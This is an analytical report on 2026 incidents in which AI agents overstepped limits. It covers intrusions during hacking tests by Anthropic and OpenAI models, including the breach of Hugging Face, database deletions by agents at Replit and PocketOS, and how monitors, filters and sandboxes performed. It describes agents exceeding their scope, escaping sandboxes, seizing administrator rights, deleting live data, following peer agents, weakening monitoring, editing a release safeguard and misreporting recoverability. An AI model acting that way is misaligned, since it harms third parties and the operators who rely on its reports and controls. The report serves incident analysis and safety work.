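The first result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying. Just before the model committed to the malicious package, hints that the target was real raised from about 11% to 88% the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the hints. In one run, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have attacked less often once it had doubts.

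The scope reminders show that a good instruction can quickly lose its effect. After a few turns of its own activity, the model tends to carry on with what it was doing, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. These figures don't measure how often models misbehave in general, because every run began with a transcript in which the model had already gone wrong.

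It is also unclear how reassuring it is that the research model stopped during the real incident. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

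Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at different points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had seen far more evidence. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question came as a private note that no operator would read (27% against 13%). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of these cases.

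Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal state with a tool that translates activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, into ordinary language. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of those, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The model may therefore have had doubts that it didn't write down. But the tool's descriptions can include made-up details. Anthropic regards the interpretability results as inconclusive by themselves, and they add little to the case for biased reasoning.

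### Simulated replications

Anthropic then built simulated scenarios that its models could go through from the beginning. In the first, a model gets a hacking exercise set on what looks like the real internet, which it can't solve within the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the second, the model gets an ordinary task in software engineering, data engineering or system administration, but can't finish it without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

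| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. An automated auditor runs the scenarios and tries to elicit bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run with severely harmful actions, the model had correctly expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way. This seriously weakens the evidence, because a model that behaves this way only in simulations it has correctly identified is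 much less of a problem.

The results for ordinary work are arguably more important, since nobody had told the models to attack anything. Most of the older models tried to cross the boundary in about half or more of their runs. Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 by Anthropic's own figures, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model here. The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary during ordinary work but still did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises, so being told to hack something probably matters a lot for that model.

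Anthropic has some evidence about why the newer models do better. It now trains models on tasks that contain a legitimate obstacle and rewards them only for accepting failure. It had a few early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but released a version of the model trained without them, which its employees had found much more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, a model grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A half-trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2. Finishing its training with more of these tasks reduced the average to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

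### Differences between models and developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol seriously attacked that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. In a separate set of workplace tasks, where the models ran into barriers such as access-denied errors, Sol tried to get round them 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Most of these workplace situations were low-stakes, but they resemble the everyday work of office agents.

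The most realistic comparison replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (about 1 in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's for behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, Astra found that a safeguard allowed releases only from a project's main branch, so it edited the release script to make an exception. Such behaviour was rare, but it happened without any mention of hacking.

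Outside testers at AISI, the British institute, took a less favourable view. They put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the prompt did not address internet access, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities and first made honest contributions to gain the developers' trust. When the prompt more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 2 of 500 runs.

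Astra often asked for permission before acting, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement. The announcement included a more flattering comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

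There is also some reason to doubt the zero results. Apollo Research found references to a possible test in 41% to 51% of samples of Astra's reasoning, depending on the reasoning setting. Given this awareness and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Comparisons across developers mostly measure cheating, a milder form of overreach. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study broke the rules of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI says that its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily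 imply intent to deceive.

Anthropic's replications show that models from the same developer can also differ widely, so a customer can't predict much about a model's behaviour from knowing who made it. Cheating on a task can involve attacking someone else's server, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in order to cheat, but a model that cheats won't necessarily do this.

### Literal obedience, false belief or disregard for limits

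One explanation for the incidents is that the models took an instruction to attack too literally. Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems were in scope, and a clear prohibition made a large difference to how both Opus 4.7 and Astra behaved. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 fairly well. The model identified the company as real and assumed it had permission, but when Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

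This explanation fits OpenAI's agents badly. Their instructions restricted them to one flaw in one program, and METR found they understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted one. One had decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

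The AISI test in July is also evidence against the literal explanation. According to OpenAI, the prompt in that test identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. The agents still took 19 actions outside the scope. The prompt didn't name the particular strangers the agents went after, but no prompt could list everyone an agent must leave alone.

The second explanation is that the models falsely believed they were in a simulation. This best fits the internal research model, which stopped in every run once it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. It can't explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which wrote that its target was real, or of the OpenAI agent that described a file it had found as part of a "massive real HF security breach". It is at best a partial explanation for Mythos 5, because the model's doubts changed its actions so little.

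The false belief may itself come from training. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which could incline a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. During training, Mythos 5 once paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a sandbox from a real system.

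The remaining explanation is a disposition to disregard limits. The best evidence for it comes from comparing different models in the same situation. In one hacking scenario, the rates of severe harm for eight Claude models ranged from 12% to 82%. Training Opus 4.8 to reward hack took it from 0% to 38% in the Hugging Face simulation. Neither the wording of the prompt nor the realism of the environment can account for these differences, although how readily a model concludes that it is in a simulation may explain some of them.

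The disposition is weaker than the phrase suggests. Nearly all the models stopped, or at least turned away from the real target, when they had recently been told clearly that it was real or off limits. They tend to treat whatever they can reach as permitted once the legitimate route has closed, though some do this far more than others. Vague instructions and false beliefs make it more likely. An agent doing ordinary work is less likely to do this than one in a hacking test, but the workplace and sandbox results make it hard to claim that it never would.

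### Whether the models went "rogue"

Woodward's objection that OpenAI's models had "not gone rogue" is correct if "rogue" means pursuing their own goals against their operators. Anthropic found no sign of that in its four cases either. But the models did act outside their authority, which is the looser sense in which many headlines used the word.

OpenAI's agents are the hardest to classify, because they did not always stick to their own tasks. METR had language models label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring, but 21 also wanted to help their peers or the group. One agent, under pressure to sacrifice its own task for the others, reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR had little time to check the labels, so the numbers are rough.

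The agents may have been obeying the wrong instructions more than rebelling. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and the message board was full of requests that looked like instructions. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). METR found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. The agents were not simply doing their assigned work, but they were trying to pass a test, so hostility towards anyone seems an unlikely motive.

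The second premise doesn't require a hostile model, because a model can break into a system just to complete a task. The harm to the victim is the same whether the intruder wanted money or a test score. As Gooding points out, a maintainer who receives malicious code from an agent probably can't see what task led to it. Motive does affect what happens next, because an agent without malicious goals will usually stop if someone tells it clearly that it has gone too far. In most of the 2026 cases, nobody was watching the agent closely enough to do that.

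## Outages and data loss caused by agents with legitimate access

Some agents have destroyed data or interrupted services using legitimate access. These accidents happened to customers using released products, whereas most of the known intrusions happened in tests and training.

### How a permitted command destroys live data

Software companies usually keep one copy of a system for customers, called production, and another for engineers to test changes on, called staging or test, whose data nobody needs. The two can look almost identical from a command line. An agent with access to both can easily send a command to the wrong one, or decide that deleting something is the quickest way past an obstacle. How serious the damage is depends on whether the command takes effect immediately and whether a usable backup survives.

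Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a July 2026 incident in which a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used a standard tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a scratch database that it can wipe before use, and the agent gave it the live one.

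The tool reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and ratings. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped and told the developer what it had done. Most of the data was restored from backups and other copies, and the site was only a personal project. The agent had permission to run commands and caused the loss by misunderstanding what one of them would do, not by disobeying anyone.

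### Replit's deletion of a customer's database

In a better-known case, the agent did disobey its user. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's organisation, the agent deleted a production database containing 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware quoted his instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and reported that the agent admitted the deletion when he asked about it.

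The agent also told Lemkin that rolling the app back to an earlier state would not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr accused the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but Lemkin also considered the possibility that it lacked information about the recovery options. That explanation is at least as likely, because a model can easily be mistaken about the tools around it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature, including its effect on databases. A less persistent owner might have believed the agent and given up on recoverable data.

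Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production databases. Until then, Lemkin's written order had been the main protection for his live data.

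The harm was fairly small. A Fast Company article, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, called the incident "not a catastrophic software failure", which seems right because Lemkin was still building the app and got his data back.

### The AWS cost tool and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* reports that the interruption lasted about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Engineers had reportedly allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in.

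The Financial Times first reported the story, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. This person described two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputes this account. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

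In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

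The two explanations are compatible. Kiro apparently chose a destructive way to fix the problem, and nothing stopped it because someone had set the permissions too broadly. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review, which The Decoder saw as conflicting with the "user error" explanation. This isn't strong evidence against Amazon's account, because companies often change their procedures after human mistakes too. The lack of customer inquiries, if true, is a good reason not to give much weight to the 13-hour duration.

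### PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS affected more people. The company makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on PocketOS's staging system. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete live data.

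Deleting the production database took 9 seconds. Railway's backups of the volume appeared to be gone too, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices to pick up cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

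Crane's post, the source of much of the later coverage, was premature about the data loss. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. The command had marked the customer's backups as deleted along with the volume, so they looked unavailable. Crane confirmed the recovery in a message dated 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

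Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported a 30-hour outage, but this seems to be a misreading. Crane had been waiting 30 hours for a definite answer from Railway at the time of the post. By then, the rental businesses were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records that lasted until Railway recovered the missing data two or three days after the deletion. Mallett also says Anthropic operates Cursor, but it only supplied the model.

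Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones were available, but conceded that Railway made it too easy to create a broad one. Both had reasons to shift the blame, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had other customers to reassure. They agree on the most important facts: the agent found a token nobody had given it for this task and deleted the volume without being asked.

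When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This account is weak evidence about what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A sensible employee would have understood that the rule covered this too, but a token that can't delete anything is a much more reliable safeguard than an instruction to a model.

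The agent's access was only partly legitimate, because PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, but for a different purpose. The agent's search for another credential resembles Opus 4.6's frequent attempts to cross its sandbox boundary in Anthropic's simulations of ordinary work. Both the agent's mistake about staging and its overreach contributed to the accident.

### Amazon's shopping site in March 2026

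In the largest disruption with a documented contribution from an AI tool, Amazon's shopping site showed customers the wrong delivery times on 2 March 2026. The incident led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors, according to Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. Amazon's internal review found that its AI tool Q was "one of the primary contributors".

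Amazon gave a narrower explanation in public. It said that only one of its recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems allowed the mistake to spread further than it should have. Amazon did not say which incident this was, but it was presumably the one on 2 March. If so, a person made the damaging change, and this is only a borderline example of an agent causing an outage.

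An Amazon briefing note gives some reason to suspect a wider problem. The note, prepared for a meeting about the company's outages, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting, which may have been because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Amazon has distinguished between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice. The distinction is reasonable for this claim because an engineer can still reject bad advice, although Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked the company for making it.

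The site had a much bigger outage three days later, on 5 March. For six hours, shoppers couldn't check out or see their account information and prices. Allmind, a financial news service, puts the loss at about 6.3 million orders, but that figure comes from a short news summary and needs stronger support. No public evidence shows that an agent caused this outage.

### Disruption by sheer volume at OpenAI

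Agents can also cause an outage without deleting anything. A server can handle only so many requests at once, and thousands of agents can exceed that limit even if each sends only a few. For example, 10,000 agents that each send one request every two seconds produce 5,000 requests per second.

OpenAI's internal package server failed in roughly this way on 4 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads a shared credential for the server, and agents needed only that credential to begin leaving each other messages there in May.

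On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights. Over the next eight days, they installed extensions that let them run commands on the server, and shared credentials and results through the message board. OpenAI's staff investigated suspicious scanning on 27 June but let the test continue. The agents stayed highly active, and late on 4 July the server became unavailable.

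OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. Responders found the agents' unauthorised account and extensions, and took the server offline later that day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI reports that the agents' activity in the wider incident did not affect its products or customers.

The agents had taken over the server by the time it failed, so this isn't a clear example of legitimate access. But OpenAI attributes the failure to the volume of their activity rather than to any destructive command. The agents could probably have caused a similar overload with the shared credential alone. It would also have been harder to prevent by having a person approve each action, because no single request would have looked dangerous.

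### Whether these are ordinary administrator errors

One could object that administrators have always deleted the wrong database, and that these cases differ only in who issued the command. The Daily WTF, a site for programmers, treated the PocketOS case as a series of basic mistakes, such as storing a token with full permissions in the company's code. Amazon makes a similar argument about Kiro.

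A competition show for the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost its entire edited season weeks before release. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* in October 2026. The backup failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage. TV4 blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

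Critics who hold administrators responsible for these incidents are largely right. Somebody gave the agents too much access, and better permissions and backups would have prevented most of the harm. But the claim is about models without adequate controls, and an agent with excessive permissions is not adequately controlled. If administrators made the mistakes the critics describe, that supports the claim that controls are often missing.

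The objection is stronger against the claim that agents make such accidents more likely. In the PocketOS case, the agent probably did make the accident more likely. The token had caused no trouble until the agent searched for a credential, and a human engineer with a login problem on a test system would rarely search unrelated files for one and then delete a storage volume. Kiro's effect is harder to judge because Amazon has not published what the engineers would have done without it.

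Determining whether agents cause more accidents than people would require accident rates for both doing similar work, and nobody seems to have published any. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that an Amazon spokesperson said the company had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents were more common with AI tools, but that Amazon provided no data that would let outsiders check this. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That shows these accidents are not isolated, but it can't establish a rate without the number of tasks the agents performed. Press reports are also a biased sample, because a database deletion is more likely to make the news when an agent did it than when an engineer did. Companies also have an incentive to describe an agent's mistake as a user's.

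### What agents change

Headlines exaggerate the importance of speed, the most striking difference between agents and people. The 9-second deletion at PocketOS mostly reflects the speed of Railway's system, and a person sending the same command would have caused the same loss just as quickly. Speed matters more when the damage takes many steps. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 files per second, which would leave almost no time for anyone to notice and interrupt.

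The time between deciding to act and acting is arguably more important. A person who plans to delete something has to find the right credential and type the command, and in that time may reconsider or ask a colleague. Abdelwahab argues that agents also have a poor sense of how much damage a command could do, and that they tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. The PocketOS agent fits the first claim, but agents don't always carry on after a mistake. Opus 5 stopped and reported its own error in July.

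Agents also take far more actions than people do, so even a low error rate can cause regular accidents. If a monitor flagged about 1 coding run in 1,600, as it did with GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI, a company running 10,000 coding tasks a day would get about six flagged runs daily. An engineer doing ten tasks a day at the same rate would average one in more than seven months of work. Most flagged runs would not destroy anything, and the rate may differ elsewhere.

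Human approval is supposed to catch dangerous actions, but it becomes less useful as the number of requests grows. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands is likely to read the next one less carefully, or to switch the prompts off. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article about PocketOS complained that many new users "set their agent to auto confirm everything". Kiro normally asks for authorisation, but its engineers reportedly let it work without intervention. These are anecdotes, and there don't seem to be good figures on how often people approve agents' commands without reading them.

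### How the damage compares with other outages

The disruptions linked to agents and AI tools are small beside the largest outages of the same period, for which no one has documented an agent's involvement:

| Disruption | Part played by AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Agent changed a live system | About 13 hours without one cost tool in one region |
| Amazon shopping site, 2 March 2026 | AI tool contributed, probably through bad advice | Nearly 120,000 lost orders |
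| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent deleted the live database | Rental businesses without recent records for two or three days |
| OpenAI package server, July 2026 | Agents overloaded it | Internal server unavailable, hacking tests paused |
| AWS, October 2025 | None documented | 15-hour outage, with ChatGPT among the services offline |
| Exchange Online, November 2026 | None documented | 450 million users without email for nearly a day |
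| US Federal Aviation Administration, November 2026 | None documented | More than 12,000 flight cancellations |

AI may have contributed indirectly to the November outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that authorities had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions came from companies patching flaws on a much larger scale (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Frontier models have found thousands of flaws, and administrators installing more fixes in less time will make more mistakes.

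This is plausible in general but doesn't explain the individual cases very well. Microsoft (2026) traced the Exchange outage to a hidden Windows defect that caused servers to fail when planned maintenance coincided with extra traffic and peak demand. The aviation outage started with a faulty router. Even if rushed patching contributed, that would be a side effect of AI's ability to find flaws, not an agent damaging a system it had access to.

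The 2 March incident at Amazon is therefore the largest documented disruption, by number of people affected, in which an AI tool played a direct part. Among cases where an agent itself issued the command, the PocketOS accident probably did the most harm, because small businesses had to resort to emergency manual work to serve their customers. Judged by its effects, it would fall around category 5 on the British scale, since it mainly hurt small organisations. Amazon is large enough for category 3, but it lost only about 2% as many orders in the 2 March incident as it reportedly lost in the outage three days later, so it is hard to call the impact on the company serious.

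## Whether missing controls caused the incidents

The third premise is that controls that would stop a model from overstepping are often missing or fail. Such failures are easy to find in the known incidents. It is harder to show that a particular control would have prevented an incident, because nobody can rerun the events of July with better precautions. The nearest substitute is to run safeguards on the recorded attacks, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both done.

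### Seven controls and their record

Developers put some controls in place before an agent starts. Isolation keeps the agent away from other systems, limited permissions restrict what it can do with the systems it reaches, and a clear scope specifies what it may touch. A stated scope isn't a control by itself because it only works if the model obeys it, but it gives a monitor or reviewer a rule to enforce.

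Other controls operate while the agent works. Request filters block dangerous tasks, live monitoring checks for problems and can stop a run, and human approval requires the agent to wait for permission before a risky step. Incident response starts once somebody notices a problem, and includes stopping the agent, repairing the damage and warning the people affected.

| Control | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's four cases | AISI's July test | PocketOS deletion |
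|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Failed: agents got out through the package server | Absent by mistake | Absent on purpose | Failed: a token on the test system reached live data |
| Limited permissions | Failed at OpenAI, partly worked at Hugging Face | Not reported | Not reported | Absent: the token allowed deletion |
| Clear scope | Present, ignored | Absent | Present but incomplete, ignored | Present, ignored |
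| Request filters | Switched off | Switched off | Switched off | Not designed for such mistakes |
| Live monitoring able to stop a run | Failed: no alert during the attack | Mostly checks of a sample afterwards | Worked after three days | Absent |
| Human approval | Absent | Absent | None reported | Did not cover the deletion |
| Incident response | Failed in June and early July, worked from 19 July | Began more than six months later in the oldest case | Stopped all runs within about an hour | Recovered the data in two or three days |

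The table makes controls seem to fail more often than they do, because a control that works usually leaves no incident to record. But in most of these incidents several controls were missing, so when one failed, no other stopped the agent.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, the models were online with no instructions about scope and no monitor that could stop them. The company had spent the spring strengthening its security and moved about 150 product engineers to that and related work, but it acknowledged that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

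OpenAI had more layers of control, but too many of them depended on the package server. Agents used that one server to communicate with each other, reach the internet and gain administrator rights.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way onto the public internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed one agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't describe any response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company knew its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. That goes slightly too far, since OpenAI doesn't say how much the team understood of what it saw.

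The next, more specific warning came on 27 June, when a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had seized administrator rights over the server the day before, but the responders evidently missed this.

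OpenAI discovered the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, after the server had failed. It took the server offline and built a new one. It also removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the flawed parts of the software and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached a public web page at 00:06 UTC.

The repairs were sensible, but they addressed only the flaw, not the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, responders had found the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response didn't yet know about it or see why it mattered. The decision to restart was therefore probably based on the view that the problem was faulty software, when the agents were also looking for ways out and sharing what they found.

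OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and agents had again taken administrator rights over the package server. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web goes further in its headline, claiming that the signals could have prevented the breach. That is probably true of the 27 June warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July, so a pause that lasted until somebody understood the message board would have prevented this particular intrusion. A pause of a day or two might have changed nothing, as the restart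 showed.

Monitoring and incident response both failed, but at different times. In an early article by The Stack, the security specialist Jason Keirstead inferred that OpenAI had done nothing to monitor the environment except record the models' output. OpenAI's later report shows that its tools raised alarms in June and on 5 July, and that people misjudged them. Keirstead's criticism fits the days of the attack much better. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that nothing alerted the researchers running the test.

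Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI assessed the risk once, at the start of the test, although an agent can acquire new abilities during a long task. He says each new ability should prompt a decision about whether the task may continue. Under that rule, somebody would at least have had to justify letting the run continue after the discovery of 27 June.

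### Trying the safeguards on recorded attacks

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks off-limits infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It compared the simple instructions it gives research models with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. OpenAI found that the rate of these attacks "can drop over 100x" under the product's settings.

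The 100-fold figure warrants some caution because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and publishes no absolute rates. OpenAI also credits the improvement to ChatGPT's settings in one place and to those of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The word "can" suggests that 100-fold was a favourable result rather than the average.

Even a real hundredfold reduction would leave some attacks when a company runs agents on this scale. If half of 10,000 agents would otherwise attack something off-limits, 50 would still do so after the reduction, and in July one agent's discovery was often enough to help many others.

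OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks actions needing elevated permissions before they run. The reviewer can block an action or ask the user about it. On recordings of the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions.

Anthropic published more detail about its three main cases. Its request filters would have blocked all three within the first 7,000 tokens of instructions. But the instructions described a hacking exercise, which the filters are designed to block, so they would have stopped the legitimate test as well.

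Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in each case, including many before the model had reached the internet, and a single flag can end a session. A customer using a released model would find it very hard to complete such an attack. But the incidents happened in hacking tests, which run without these filters, so the filters don't solve the problem there.

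The action reviewer in Claude Code is more relevant, because it judges each step and, if it blocks one, lets the agent carry on with something else. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic concludes that the reviewer would have stopped two of the three attacks.

A reviewer can stop an attack without blocking every action, because an attack needs many steps to succeed. If an attack requires five particular actions and the reviewer has a 55% chance of blocking each, all five get through less than 2% of the time. If the chance of blocking each is 7%, all five get through about 70% of the time. An agent that retries will succeed more often. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone. Anthropic hasn't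 tested how often Mythos 5 would eventually succeed.

Monitors can also fail. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

OpenAI is more confident about its new system for monitoring the agents' reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them if the people who got the alert decided to do so, but in June, people with a similar warning decided not to.

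All these results come from companies testing their own safeguards after the incidents, on cases they already understood. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it built them in response to those incidents. An attack that nobody has seen before would be a harder test. High catch rates also mean little without the rate of false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every action would catch every attack. Anthropic acknowledges that it leaves its filters and its action reviewer out of hacking tests because they flag so much.

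Accidents with released products are another reason for caution. The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS were commercial products in ordinary use, with whatever safeguards their makers normally supplied. Production safeguards would probably have prevented most of the intrusions during tests. They protect less well against an agent that uses a valid token to delete the wrong thing, because the command need not look like hacking.

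### Whether ordinary engineering would have been enough

Many security practitioners think a badly built sandbox was the main cause of the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI isolated the agents but let them all reach one shared component with network access. Browser developers, by contrast, assume that an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox, so they put further defences behind it.

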